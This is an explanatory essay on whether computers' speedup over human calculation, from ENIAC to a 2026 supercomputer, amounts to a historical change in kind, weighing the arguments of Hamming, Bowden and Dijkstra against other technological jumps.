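# Whether the speed of computers is a new kind of change in history

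## How much faster do computers calculate than people?

Computers calculate many millions of times faster than people. Since the 1960s, some computing pioneers have argued that a speedup this large makes the computer more than another tool, and its arrival a new kind of change in history. Others think the computer only extends older changes, or point out that most of life continues at its old pace.

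How much faster computers calculate than people depends a good deal on what we count. A person with pencil and paper needs more than a minute to multiply two five-digit numbers. The fastest supercomputer on the public rankings in late 2026 completes about two billion billion operations every second, on longer numbers, which makes it about twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster. If we count only how quickly one step can follow another, the difference shrinks to about eleven orders of magnitude.

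### Calculation by hand, by gears and by ENIAC

Until the middle of the twentieth century a "computer" was usually a person. Observatories, almanac offices and armies employed people to do long calculations by hand or with a desk machine. In Big Think's *How the Industrial Revolution invented modern computing*, David Alan Grier, who wrote a book about human computers, describes how French astronomers in the eighteenth century predicted when Halley's comet would return. Two calculated the positions of planets, a third followed the comet, and they arranged the work so that they could check it. The job took about a month. The offices that produced nautical almanacs, the books of star positions that ships' captains used to find their longitude, made this division of labour routine.

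Much of the effort went into catching mistakes. In the late eighteenth century, the almanac offices in London and Paris found ways to expose errors by working their results backwards with a different method. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, later noticed that two people who do the same calculation in the same way tend to make the same errors, so simply repeating a calculation is a poor check.

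Desk machines sped up arithmetic less than one might expect. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) reports a 1909 test by Burroughs, which sold adding machines. A clerk took nine minutes to add up figures by hand and a minute and a half with the machine, a sixfold speedup. Nordhaus also describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo between an abacus champion and the U.S. Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan. The abacus champion added columns of fifty numbers in 75 seconds, while the operator took 120.

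Nordhaus allows a person seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Multiplying ten-digit numbers involves four times as many digit-by-digit products, so it would take more than five minutes by hand. An electric desk calculator of the 1940s took about ten seconds to do the same multiplication. The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical machine that took its instructions from paper tape, took about six seconds to multiply numbers of more than twenty digits, according to a history hosted by Atari Archives.

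Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, for the U.S. Army. The War Department (1946) reported that it could do an addition in 1/5000 of a second and a multiplication by a ten-digit number in 1/360 of a second. By these figures, ENIAC multiplied about 3,600 times faster than a desk calculator and more than 100,000 times faster than a person with a pencil.

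The Army wanted the machine for firing tables, the booklets from which gunners read the angle at which to fire for a given distance, wind and temperature. A table rested on a couple of thousand trajectories or more, and requests for tables came in at about six a day. The laboratory fell behind. At one point it had more than 100 female students at work, as Polachek (1997), in *Before the ENIAC*, recalls, and the War Department put the staff needed to complete the tables at about 200 trained computers. The Army historian Moye (1996), in *ENIAC*, gives the times for one trajectory, that of a shell that stays in the air for 60 seconds:

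| Method | Time for one trajectory | Speed relative to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled person with a desk calculator | about 20 hours | 1 |
| Differential analyser | 15 minutes | 80 |
| ENIAC | 30 seconds | 2,400 |

The time the calculation took by hand is uncertain. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives it as 12 hours, which would reduce ENIAC's lead to a factor of 1,440. Most of the lead over a person came from the differential analyser, a mechanical device with turning shafts that could handle only a restricted class of problems. It was 80 times as fast as a person, and ENIAC was 30 times as fast as the analyser.

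The same announcement contains a much larger number. The War Department claimed that ENIAC's first problem would have taken a trained human computer 100 years, which is 200,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. ENIAC's electronics ran for two hours, so the ratio is 100,000 to 1. But the whole job took two weeks, because people had to review results and attend to the details of operation, and the ratio of 100 years to two weeks is 2,600 to 1. Both ratios depend on a press release's estimate for a job that nobody had done by hand.

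### What counts as speed

Some of these discrepancies come from rough record-keeping, but a good part comes from the word "speed", which covers several quantities.

Serial speed is how quickly one step follows another in a single chain of calculation. Throughput is the total number of operations completed per second, including those done side by side. Hiring more human computers increases throughput but not serial speed. Two hundred people can finish 200 trajectories in the 20 hours that one person needs for one. They cannot finish a single trajectory in six minutes, because each point on the shell's path is calculated from the point before, so the second person would have to wait for the first.

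A third way to compare computers with people is by the energy each uses per operation. The War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946) gives ENIAC's power draw as 150 kilowatts. At 5,000 additions a second, each addition used 30 joules. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so an addition that takes a person seven seconds uses about 700 joules. ENIAC was therefore some 35,000 times faster than a person at adding, but only about 23 times more energy-efficient.

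Reliability also affects how long a calculation takes, because someone has to redo one that breaks off near the end or comes out wrong. An almanac office that checked its results by working backwards from them did much of its arithmetic twice. The engineers' own *Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines* claimed that ENIAC was more accurate than machines of the analyser's type, an advantage that the timings for a trajectory don't reflect.

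### Two centuries in one series

Nordhaus made the most careful attempt to put people, adding machines and computers on one scale. He collected usable price and performance figures for 253 devices, and set the speed of a person calculating by hand equal to one. No single test suits both a clerk and a modern processor, so he linked several. For the oldest machines he used addition time, since hardly any commercial machine before the Second World War did anything but add. For computers up to about 1975 he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which also accounts for memory and the time taken to move data in and out. For later machines he used benchmark tests, which time a computer as it runs a suite of real programs.

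To connect the ends of the chain he drew on a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The denominator is the average time per operation in a workload with seven additions for every multiplication. For a person who adds in seven seconds and multiplies in 80, that average is about 16 seconds. The numerator measures how much information each operation delivers, so a machine scores higher if it handles longer numbers or has more memory.

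Nordhaus then checked whether the chained series had drifted. A colleague timed an ordinary personal computer on a run of multiplications and on a trillion additions of five-digit numbers, which took 315 seconds. By Moravec's formula, these timings made the computer 470 billion times as powerful as a person. The chained series gave 410 billion, which is close after so many links. On addition alone, the computer did about 3.2 billion a second and a person does one in seven seconds, a ratio of 22 billion. Nordhaus's index puts the computer's advantage almost twenty times as high because it also counts memory, word length and multiplication.

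He found that computing power rose about two trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. The price of a calculation fell by a factor of seven trillion. Measured in hours of work, the price fell even more, by a factor of 73 trillion, because wages rose.

Almost all of the gain over human calculation came after 1944 or 1945. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Before the 1940s, computing improved by about 3 percent a year, close to the rate for the economy as a whole. After 1945 it improved by an average of 45 percent a year on a logarithmic scale, so it doubled roughly every eighteen months.

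Nordhaus considered only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940 reasonably well documented, and estimates for the same device can differ by a factor of three. But growth before the war was slow even allowing for errors of that size. If the calculators were 30 times as capable as the clerk rather than ten, growth from 1850 to the war would still have been only around 4 percent a year.

A harder problem is that the tasks changed. By 2000 the benchmarks included chess, image recognition and quantum physics, which no office of clerks could have attempted. Nordhaus thinks this makes his figures too low, since an index built on today's tasks would have risen even faster. Arguably, "two trillion times faster" also means less when the clerks could not have done the tasks at all.

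### The machines of 2026

LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, ranked first in the November 2026 TOP500 list (TOP500, 2026). It reached 2.198 exaflop/s, or 2.198 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, on HPL, a test in which the computer solves a very large set of linear equations.

About half of the operations in such a test are additions and half are multiplications. By Nordhaus's timings, a person would take an average of (7 + 80) ÷ 2 = 43.5 seconds per operation. In that time LineShine completes 2.198 × 10¹⁸ × 43.5 ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, so it is about 10²⁰ (a hundred billion billion) times as fast. Eight billion people working without sleep would need about 380 years to match one second of the machine's work.

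This still overstates people's speed, because LineShine works with numbers of about 16 digits and the people work with only five. The time needed for addition grows in proportion to the number of digits, and the time for multiplication grows in proportion to its square. With 16-digit numbers, a person would therefore average about 420 seconds per operation, which brings the ratio to 9 × 10²⁰. Nordhaus counted one such operation per second as equal to the work of roughly 475 people, so the two estimates agree well.

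LineShine's lead over the person is much smaller in serial speed, the rate at which it can complete a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Its processors run at 1.55 gigahertz, or 1.55 billion clock ticks per second, according to the June edition of the list from TOP500 (2026), which is slower than many laptops. If each tick completed one step, a generous assumption, the machine would be about 70 billion times faster than the person. The rest of its lead comes from doing about 1.4 billion operations at once on every tick, spread over 13.8 million processor cores.

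| Measure | LineShine | One person with a pencil | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, HPL test | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second | one in 43.5 seconds | about 10²⁰ |
| Throughput, HPCG test | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second | one in 43.5 seconds | about 10¹⁸ |
| Serial speed, at most | 1.55 × 10⁹ steps a second | one in 43.5 seconds | about 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Energy | 5.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule | one per 4,350 joules | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |

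HPCG is a test in which the processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, and LineShine runs it at 1 percent of its HPL speed. Many scientific programs behave more like HPCG than like HPL, so the HPCG speed is a better guide to how fast they run.

The gain since ENIAC is uneven in the same way. A chain of additions runs at most about 300,000 times faster on LineShine than it did in 1946, while throughput is more than 400 trillion times higher. Growth in the leading machine's speed has also slowed somewhat. Nordhaus noted that it was 87 percent a year between 1993 and 2006. LineShine is 7,800 times faster than the leader of November 2006, which works out to 57 percent a year over the two decades since.

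Chips for AI achieve still higher throughput, partly by giving up precision. Lux, a new American supercomputer, has over 4,000 of AMD's MI355X chips. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its peak as 40 exaflops for four-bit numbers and 0.317 exaflops for the 64-bit numbers used in scientific work. That is about 10¹⁶ four-bit operations a second for each chip, and less than a hundredth as many 64-bit operations. A four-bit number can take only sixteen values, so someone who knew the multiplication table by heart could do one operation in about a second. One chip therefore matches about 10¹⁶ people at this very easy arithmetic. Most of the new hardware now goes into AI data centres rather than machines on the TOP500 list. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch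 AI put the largest known ones at the equivalent of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips in November 2026.

### Beyond arithmetic

These ratios matter to more than accountants, astronomers and gunners because computers can do more than arithmetic. ENIAC could also compare two numbers and follow one of two courses of calculation depending on which was larger. With that ability, arithmetic and enough memory, a machine can carry out any procedure that someone can write down as a sequence of definite steps. Setting up a problem on ENIAC was laborious because people had to do it with switches and cables, and the 30 seconds for a trajectory don't include that work. ENIAC's successor, EDVAC, held its instructions in memory alongside the numbers, so a new program could be loaded as quickly as new data. Donald Knuth's *Von Neumann's First Computer Program* analyses the earliest surviving program for a machine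 of this type, which the mathematician John von Neumann wrote to sort records into order. Sorting, searching a text, checking a signature and choosing a chess move all break down into the same kind of small steps, and each step runs at electronic speed. No earlier calculating machine had sped up so many other kinds of work. But somebody has to find the steps, and a poor procedure can take too long however fast the computer is.

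### What "a difference in kind" could mean

In 1953 B. V. Bowden, who worked for the British computer maker Ferranti, already expected computers to bring "a second Industrial Revolution". But he wrote in *Faster Than Thought* that he could not put a number on how much they would help clerks, because nobody had proposed a unit for "brain power". The same caution applies to a ratio of 10²⁰. It measures arithmetic, and no ratio is large enough by itself to turn a difference of degree into a difference in kind. People who claim that the computer's speed is a difference in kind must mean something more, usually one of three things.

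They may mean that a result now arrives in time for someone to use it. A calculation of tomorrow's weather is useful as a forecast if it takes an hour, but not if it takes two days. But the astronomers who spent a month on Halley's comet were predicting something that happens about every 75 years, so a machine that did their sums in a millionth of a second would have saved them a month of drudgery without making the prediction more timely.

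They may mean that a system behaves differently once some part of it speeds up. A driver who sees the road one second late corrects too late, then corrects the correction, and the car begins to weave. This is a different kind of driving from that of someone who sees the road a tenth of a second late, not just a slightly worse one. Such a change can happen even when nobody is waiting for an answer, and it can be for the worse.

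Or they may mean that old concepts no longer fit. A firing table lists answers that people worked out beforehand, because no gunner could wait 20 hours for one. A fast enough machine beside the gun can calculate each shot as needed, using the current wind, which leaves little reason to have a table. This is the hardest of the three claims to test, since people can broaden the meaning of an old word a great deal before they give it up. "Computer" itself went from the name of a job to the name of a machine within a few years of ENIAC.

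## Is the speed of computers without precedent?

In December 1961 Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, told a symposium in Denver that the computer was far more than a fast calculator. He based this on the size of the speedup, and in 1963 he published the argument as "Intellectual Implications of the Computer Revolution". Lord Bowden and the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra later argued from large numbers too. The three arguments rest on different premises, and Dijkstra's went furthest.

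### Hamming's factor of ten

A blog post, Stuff Nobody Cares About's *In 1961 Dr. Richard W. Hamming Predicted The Harmful Effects*, summarises the talk. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. When a technology improves by an order of magnitude, it produces fundamentally new effects.
2. Computers calculate at least six orders of magnitude faster than people do by hand, at about a thousandth of the cost and with greater reliability.
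3. So computers will produce fundamentally new effects, however much they resemble older calculating machines.

Hamming's estimate that computers are a million times as fast as a person with a desk calculator is about right. In *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, Hamming (1997) gives the person one operation every 20 seconds, so a machine a million times as fast would do 50,000 a second. That is between the speed of the IBM 701, a computer of the early 1950s that did about 1,000 operations a second, and that of the fastest single-processor machines of 1990, which did a billion.

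The claim about orders of magnitude is the doubtful part. Hamming probably meant it as a rule of thumb, since his book says only that a factor of ten "typically" has this effect. Elsewhere in the book he argues that this happens because people who mechanise a job rarely end up making the same product. Manufacturers who moved from hand work to machines replaced most of their screws and bolts with rivets and welds, and firms that mechanised their accounts had to change their accounting. On this view, a large gain in speed makes new effects possible, and they appear when somebody redesigns the work to use it, which can take a while. Even in 1961, Hamming thought scientists were only beginning to explore what computers could do.

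When IBM proposed to build 18 of its 701 computers, Hamming and a group of expert colleagues all believed that these would saturate the market for many years, because they thought only of the calculations they were already doing.

Hamming made a similar mistake with the fast Fourier transform, a method of splitting a signal into its frequencies. For N data points it takes roughly N log N operations, where the obvious method takes N². With a thousand points, that means about 10,000 operations instead of a million. The statistician John Tukey suggested the basic idea to Hamming when Hamming's machine couldn't carry it out. By the time Tukey raised it again some years later, Hamming had a better machine, but he remembered the idea only as one of Tukey's few bad ones and didn't pursue it. The method later transformed whole areas of science and engineering.

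Stories like these are good evidence that people underrate large speedups. They are weaker evidence that every factor of ten brings something new, because Hamming didn't count the cases in which little changed. The differential analyser calculated a shell's path 80 times as fast as a person could, nearly two factors of ten, and the Army used it to make the same kind of firing table as before. In the lecture *Digital Filters*, Hamming (1995) also remarked that people who saw no essential difference between computers and desk calculators never contributed much to the development of computers. That may well be true, but people who find a machine unremarkable don't usually devote their careers to it, so it doesn't show that they were wrong.

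Even if the rule about factors of ten holds, it doesn't make computers unique, because it applies equally to cars and telegraphs. Computers increased speed by more factors of ten than other inventions did, so they would have brought more new effects, but of the same general kind. Hamming seems to have been content with that. When he looked for a historical parallel in 1961, he chose the revolutions of Copernicus and Darwin, which changed people's ideas of themselves and had nothing to do with speed.

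### Bowden's comparison with travel

In 1972, Lord Bowden, who had edited *Faster Than Thought*, compared the speed of calculation with the speed of travel. He reckoned that travel had become about ten thousand times faster from walking to satellites, while calculation had become a million times faster. A walker covers about 5 kilometres an hour and a satellite in low orbit about 28,000, so travel became only about 5,600 times faster, and the gap is wider than he estimated.

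We need two more premises to draw a conclusion about history from these numbers. The first is that faster travel transformed the world, which few people would dispute. The second is that a larger increase in speed brings a larger transformation. This is much harder to defend, because extra speed isn't equally useful in every activity. An astronaut in low orbit goes round the Earth in about an hour and a half, and doing it in a second would not bring any more places on Earth within reach. Calculation has no such limit, since a faster machine can take on a more detailed version of the same problem. An extra factor of a hundred may therefore matter more in calculation than in travel, or much less if nobody needs the extra detail.

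A figure in Hamming's book shows that a huge ratio can mean little. When telephone signals were continuous, a call across North America passed through about 60 amplifiers, each of which strengthened the signal a hundredfold. The total amplification was therefore 100⁶⁰, or 10¹²⁰, which is a hundred orders of magnitude more than LineShine's speed advantage over a person with a pencil. This amplification only made up for the losses along the wire, so that the person at the other end could hear the caller.

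### Dijkstra's hierarchy of levels

Dijkstra began work as a programmer in 1952 and won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, twenty years later. In his award lecture, Dijkstra, in *The Humble Programmer*, played down the sort of effect that Hamming and Bowden had in mind. The influence of computers as tools, he predicted, would be "but a ripple on the surface of our culture". He expected a much deeper influence from the intellectual challenge of programming them. His reasoning was roughly this:

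1. People cope with something large by dividing it into parts, and the parts into smaller parts.
2. The number of levels they need grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the whole and its smallest part.
3. A programmer has to bridge a ratio of a billion or more within a single technology, which nobody in any other profession has to do.
4. So programming demands deeper hierarchies of concepts than any earlier work.

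We can write the step about logarithms as a formula:

number of levels ≈ log(whole ÷ smallest part) ÷ log(ratio between neighbouring levels)

Dijkstra took each level to be about ten times finer than the one above it. In 1972 an instruction took less than a microsecond and a program might run for hours, a ratio he put at 10¹⁰, or ten levels. He returned to the argument in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), where he compared a microsecond with half an hour, a ratio of 1.8 billion, or a little over nine levels. He pointed out that storage spans a similar range, from a single bit to a few hundred megabytes.

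By the same formula, a human computer with a desk machine needs only three or four levels, because a trajectory that takes 20 hours to calculate, at 20 seconds per operation, requires 3,600 operations. Human computers could in theory reach Dijkstra's ratio, but 1.8 billion operations at that pace would take more than 1,100 years. His argument therefore does depend on speed, because a fast enough machine can fit so many steps into one job that nobody could follow them one at a time.

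Other fields span larger ratios. A town ten kilometres across is about 10¹⁸ times as wide as an atomic nucleus. But the town planner, the architect and the solid-state physicist each deal with a few of the levels in between, while a programmer may have to think about everything from the purpose of the program down to a single instruction. Dijkstra objected strongly to describing the computer as a bigger and faster cash register. He thought this analogy was far worse than comparing a supersonic jet with a crawling baby, because the jet is only a thousand times as fast.

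He concluded from this that the computer is a "radical novelty", something so unlike the past that analogies with familiar things do more harm than good. He thought people have to approach it with a blank mind, much as a student of quantum mechanics has to learn a language that doesn't translate into the old one. Because this claim is about concepts and Hamming's was about effects, someone could consistently accept either and reject the other.

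Dijkstra's argument has a gap, though. A large ratio makes a deep hierarchy possible but not necessary. A program that adds one to a counter a billion times is a single loop that anybody can understand. A watch with a perpetual calendar may tick five times a second and contain a wheel that turns once every four years to track leap years. The ratio is about 600 million, and watchmakers were building such watches long before electronic computers. Whether a program needs nine levels depends on how much people ask of it. Dijkstra came close to saying so in 1972, when he blamed programmers' difficulties on ambition. Machines had become more than a thousand times as powerful, and society had raised its demands in proportion.

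The logarithmic scale also weakens Dijkstra's argument, because each tenfold gain in speed adds just one level. LineShine's clock ticks about 1,550 times in a microsecond, so half an hour of its work has only three more levels than half an hour in Dijkstra's example. Its processors also do an enormous number of operations in parallel, but these largely repeat the same work on different data. If computers are unprecedented because of the depth of their hierarchy, then most of the novelty had arrived by the 1970s, despite the huge gains in speed since.

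### Why one wrong bit matters

In 1988 Dijkstra added another radical novelty that doesn't appear in his 1972 lecture. He called the computer the first large-scale digital device. Most things people grow up with behave continuously. If you press a little harder on a pencil, the line gets a little thicker, and a violinist who misplaces a finger slightly plays slightly out of tune. This lets us test things with only a few trials. To find out whether a hammer suits a range of nails, we can try the smallest and the largest and safely assume that it will work for those in between.

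Changing a single bit in a program may leave the result the same, make it wildly different, or stop the program from running at all. We learn little about how a program handles most inputs by testing only the smallest and the largest.

This part of the case hardly depends on speed. A person who follows a sheet of instructions with one wrong sign will get a wrong answer at any pace. Dijkstra himself noted that the cash register and the typewriter are partly digital, since a typist can strike Q or W but not a mixture. Speed is relevant only to the words "large-scale", because a slow machine would never finish a program with billions of steps.

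Speed cannot make up for the problem either. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, pairs of 64-bit numbers, so LineShine would need about five trillion years to check a multiplication program on every pair, even if each check took only one operation. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal errors but can never show that there are none, and that programmers should prove their programs correct instead. His conclusion does not depend on computers having become faster since 1950.

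### What his colleagues thought

Dijkstra gave the talk at a computer science conference in February 1989. Later that year, Denning (1989) printed it in *Teaching Computing Science* with seven replies and Dijkstra's answer. Most of the argument was about how to teach programming, but several replies discussed the question of novelty.

Hamming, one of the critics, wrote that enormous changes of scale are more common than Dijkstra supposed, although the two men might seem to agree on this point. His examples were signalling bandwidth and particle accelerators, whose size and power consumption had grown just as dramatically. The telephone network was immensely complex before the first electronic computer, and Hamming thought it was probably still more complex than any computer. Small errors can do serious damage in ordinary language too, such as a missing "not" in a contract.

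David Parnas, a software engineer, also had a counterexample from older technology. A small change in the input to a bridge or a circuit produces a very large response near its resonant frequency, and engineers had learned to deal with that. They had also used Dijkstra's own remedy for complexity, dividing a problem into parts, with great success in other fields. Parnas thought only time could settle whether programming needed a new way of thinking or just more careful engineering.

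Resonance doesn't fully answer Dijkstra's point. An engineer can calculate which frequencies are dangerous and avoid them, and the structure behaves smoothly at the others, whereas a programmer has no general method for finding the dangerous bits. But William Scherlis of Carnegie Mellon University observed that designers of large programs deliberately create something like continuity. They arrange a system so that users can add a small feature with little work, even if the parts underneath are as brittle as Dijkstra described. Scherlis mostly agreed with Dijkstra about the range of scales. He wrote that other engineered systems also span large ranges, but few have such a uniform structure from top to bottom.

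This seems to me to be the most defensible version of Dijkstra's claim, and it is considerably more modest than the original.

The replies were more about what the computer's newness would justify than about whether it was new. Terry Winograd, who had worked on early artificial intelligence, agreed that computers differ from other devices in the ways Dijkstra described, but he saw no reason to throw away the experience of other engineers. Jacques Cohen of Brandeis University doubted that people could change as abruptly as Dijkstra wanted, since even political revolutions had taken place fairly gradually. In his answer, Dijkstra defended formal mathematics at some length and didn't return to the question of novelty.

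### A forecast that failed

By then there was already some evidence about whether programming needed a break with the past. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra had predicted that well before the end of the 1970s, programmers would be able to build the kind of systems that were straining their abilities at the time with only a few percent of the labour, and that the results would be virtually free of bugs.

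He gave reasons for each part. At a conference in Garmisch in 1968, the industry had admitted that it had a software crisis. Manufacturers expected hardware prices to fall by a factor of ten within a decade, and he thought nobody would tolerate the cost of software after that. He also thought the change was technically possible, mainly because programmers could restrict themselves to programs that a person can understand, and could develop each program alongside a proof that it is correct.

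Dijkstra's remedy, formal proof, had not caught on by 1988, when he was still complaining that the industry relied on testing and called software engineering "The Doomed Discipline". The replies in Denning suggest why. Richard Karp, who designed algorithms, thought that a formal proof of even a moderately complex program involved more tedious detail than people could bear. M. H. van Emden, a specialist in programming languages, liked the idea of proofs but expected them to solve only the smaller part of the problem. He thought the larger part was that people don't know exactly what they want a complex system to do until they have used one.

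Winograd pointed out that a huge number of complicated programs worked without proofs. This counts against Dijkstra's stronger claim. If past experience had been useless, programmers who relied on it should have failed. Instead they got by with testing, repairs and borrowed engineering habits, and produced software that was useful but full of errors. Dijkstra had warned in 1972 against expecting the future to be a smooth extrapolation of the recent past, but people who expected that would have done better than he did in this case.

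### Other large jumps

We can check Hamming's objection about scale, starting with the Atlantic telegraph. In August 1858 Queen Victoria sent the American president a 98-word message over the first cable. It took about 16 hours, while a steamship needed about ten days. That cable failed within weeks, but its 1866 successor carried about eight words a minute and could have delivered the same message in 12 minutes.

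Explosives made an even larger jump. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, about 3,400 times its own weight. By about 1960 the United States had a bomb that weighed under five tonnes and could release as much energy as up to 25 million tonnes of TNT.

In 1996, Nordhaus calculated how much light people could buy with an hour's work, as he later did for computing. The amount of light rose more than 40,000-fold between 1800, when people burned candles, and 1992, when they had compact fluorescent bulbs.

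The table compares these with Hamming's own examples, accelerators and bandwidth, and with Nordhaus's figure for the price of computing, measured in hours of work. All the factors are approximate.

| Technology | Measure | Factor | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic messages | time to deliver 98 words, from steamship to second cable | 1,200 | 1858–1866 |
| Light | amount that an hour's work buys | over 40,000 | 1800–1992 |
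| Explosives | energy for the weight of the bomb, compared with TNT | 3,400, later 5 million | 1945, later 1960 |
| Particle accelerators | energy of each particle in the beam | 85 million | 1931–2022 |
| Atlantic cables | bits per second through one cable | 60 trillion | 1866–2021 |
| Computing | amount of calculation that an hour's work buys | 73 trillion | 1850–2006 |

Computing speed grew by the largest factor, but only by a small margin. An early Atlantic telegraph cable carried eight words a minute, or about four bits a second, while a cable that Google brought into service in 2021 can carry about 250 trillion bits a second. The capacity of Atlantic cables therefore grew by nearly the same factor as computing speed, over nearly the same length of time.

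The comparison is imperfect because the figure for cables measures capacity, while the one for computing measures price. The two records also partly reflect the same progress in electronics, since a modern cable needs fast electronics at each end. If we compare throughput instead of price, LineShine's lead of 10²⁰ over a person puts computing well ahead. Still, whether the size of the jump is unprecedented depends on the measure.

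### How sudden was it?

A technology can improve by a large factor all at once or over centuries. *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), a study by Katja Grace and colleagues for the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden cases. It measured how many years of progress, at the rate before an invention, the invention delivered in one step. Ten inventions clearly delivered more than a hundred years' worth. The Atlantic cables of 1858 and 1866 each delivered more than a thousand years' worth, and nuclear weapons delivered several thousand. Some less famous examples, such as the George Washington Bridge, delivered a hundred years' worth or more.

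No computer is among the ten. ENIAC might have a claim, though, and we can estimate it with the same method:

years of progress = log(improvement) ÷ log(1 + earlier annual growth)

Computing improved by about 3 percent a year before the 1940s. ENIAC multiplied some 2,000 times as fast as the Harvard Mark I, equal to about 260 years of progress at that rate. It calculated shell trajectories 30 times as fast as the differential analyser, equal to 115 years of progress. If earlier growth was 4 percent a year, which is also consistent with the uncertain records, the jumps equal roughly 195 and 87 years. So ENIAC was a sudden jump by the standards of most technologies, but the telegraph and the atomic bomb were far more sudden.

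ENIAC also accounts for only a small part of the increase in speed. It added about 35,000 times as fast as a person, which is between four and five of the roughly twenty orders of magnitude between a person with a pencil and LineShine. Steady improvement after ENIAC produced the rest.

### How long did it last?

That steady improvement is much more unusual than the initial jump. Nordhaus's rate of 45 percent a year after 1945, on his logarithmic scale, means a factor of ten about every five years. The fastest supercomputers improved at almost exactly the same pace between 2006 and 2026. Light became cheaper by 5 to 6 percent a year, so its price took about four decades to fall by a factor of ten.

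Progress more commonly stops after a spectacular start, as it did with explosives. Between 1945 and 1960, the energy a bomb released for its weight rose by another factor of about 1,500, which was faster than the average pace of computing over fifteen years. The increase then stopped because designers were getting close to the most energy that nuclear reactions can release from a given weight of fuel, and because the armed forces had little use for bigger bombs.

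Hamming expected the speed of computers to level off as well, at least for those with a single processor. He argued that parts are made of atoms and signals can't travel faster than light, which limits how quickly one step can follow another. An equation that Los Alamos had fitted to the fastest machines put the limit at about 3.6 billion operations a second. LineShine's clock of 1.55 billion ticks a second suggests he was not far wrong about serial speed. Growth continued because engineers switched to increasing throughput by running more and more processors in parallel. Hamming foresaw this as a possible new curve that would start to rise where the old one flattened, but he couldn't tell how far it would go.

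If his rule about factors of ten is even roughly correct, the long series of increases in speed matters more than the size of any one increase. People who worked with the telegraph had decades to learn to use one great change, while programmers faced another tenfold increase every five years or so, often before they had finished redesigning their work around the last one.

### How many uses does it have?

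Computers also have more uses than most of the other inventions in the table. Thomas (1965) wrote in *Computers* that few people directly need a nuclear reactor or a missile, but she could foresee a day when all businesses and most individuals would use computers. A magazine had already listed 600 areas of application. Her examples include oil refineries, cement factories, railway wagons and blackjack. Pillsbury, the food company, used a computer to work out the cheapest nutritious recipe for its cake mixes, a job that had taken a dietitian four hours and now took 40 seconds.

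Computers are better compared with electricity or writing, which people also use for nearly everything, than with an Atlantic cable or a lamp, which only carries messages or gives light however much it improves. Hamming, who wrote the foreword to Thomas's book, classed the computer with language and mathematics as a tool for the mind. None of these is important mainly because it made something many times faster.

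Computers can do many kinds of work because people can program them. Speed alone would not have given them that range, but it helped people use it. When IBM's John Backus and his colleagues proposed FORTRAN, a language that let people write programs in something like ordinary algebra, most programmers objected that it would waste too much machine time. Hamming had his programmer use it anyway and rewrite only the most heavily used parts by hand. With about the same effort, his group produced almost ten times as much as the others did. Programmers could accept the waste only because machines were fast, and each further gain in speed let them accept more of it in exchange for programs that were easier to write.

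## When does a difference in speed become a difference in kind?

A tenfold speedup can transform one activity and barely affect another, but Hamming's rule applies equally to both. His rule rests on a more general idea, that a large enough change in quantity becomes a change in quality. Karl Marx held a version of this idea, and the physicist Philip Anderson, who like Hamming worked at Bell Laboratories, gave its best-known scientific defence.

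### Anderson's molecules

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) argued that each level of size and complexity needs its own concepts, so biology is not just applied chemistry, and psychology is not just applied biology. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out how large collections of particles behave, so physicists who know the laws still have more than details left to fill in.

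Anderson's first example happens to involve speed. A molecule of ammonia is a small pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. About 30 billion times a second, the nitrogen atom slips through the base to the other side and turns the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it turns over at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and in theory it turns over too, but when Anderson wrote, nobody had seen it do so at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules have about 40 atoms, and the ones that living things make all spiral the same way and never turn over.

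The same laws apply to all four molecules. Yet a chemist can usually ignore which way round an ammonia molecule is, because it turns over long before an ordinary measurement ends, while the handedness of a sugar is a fixed property. The difference in degree has become a difference in kind because the sugar molecule takes far longer to turn over than anyone could wait.

Anderson was writing about the number of particles, though, not speed. The sudden changes he had in mind, such as a metal becoming a superconductor, are mathematically sharp only in an infinitely large system, and real systems only come close. He also doubted that these simple physical cases were a useful parallel for how complexity arises in living things and cultures. He gave no rule for how much more is needed before something becomes different. His paper makes it hard to dismiss a claim about computers because they "only"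 do more of the same, but it doesn't establish any such claim. He ended with an exchange in which F. Scott Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway replies that they have more money, presumably to suggest that both were right.

### Faster than what?

For computers, as for molecules, we have to ask which other timescale to compare their speed with. Anders Sandberg observes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. When we say something has become faster, we mean that more of it now happens in the time other things take, or that it now happens before an event it used to follow.

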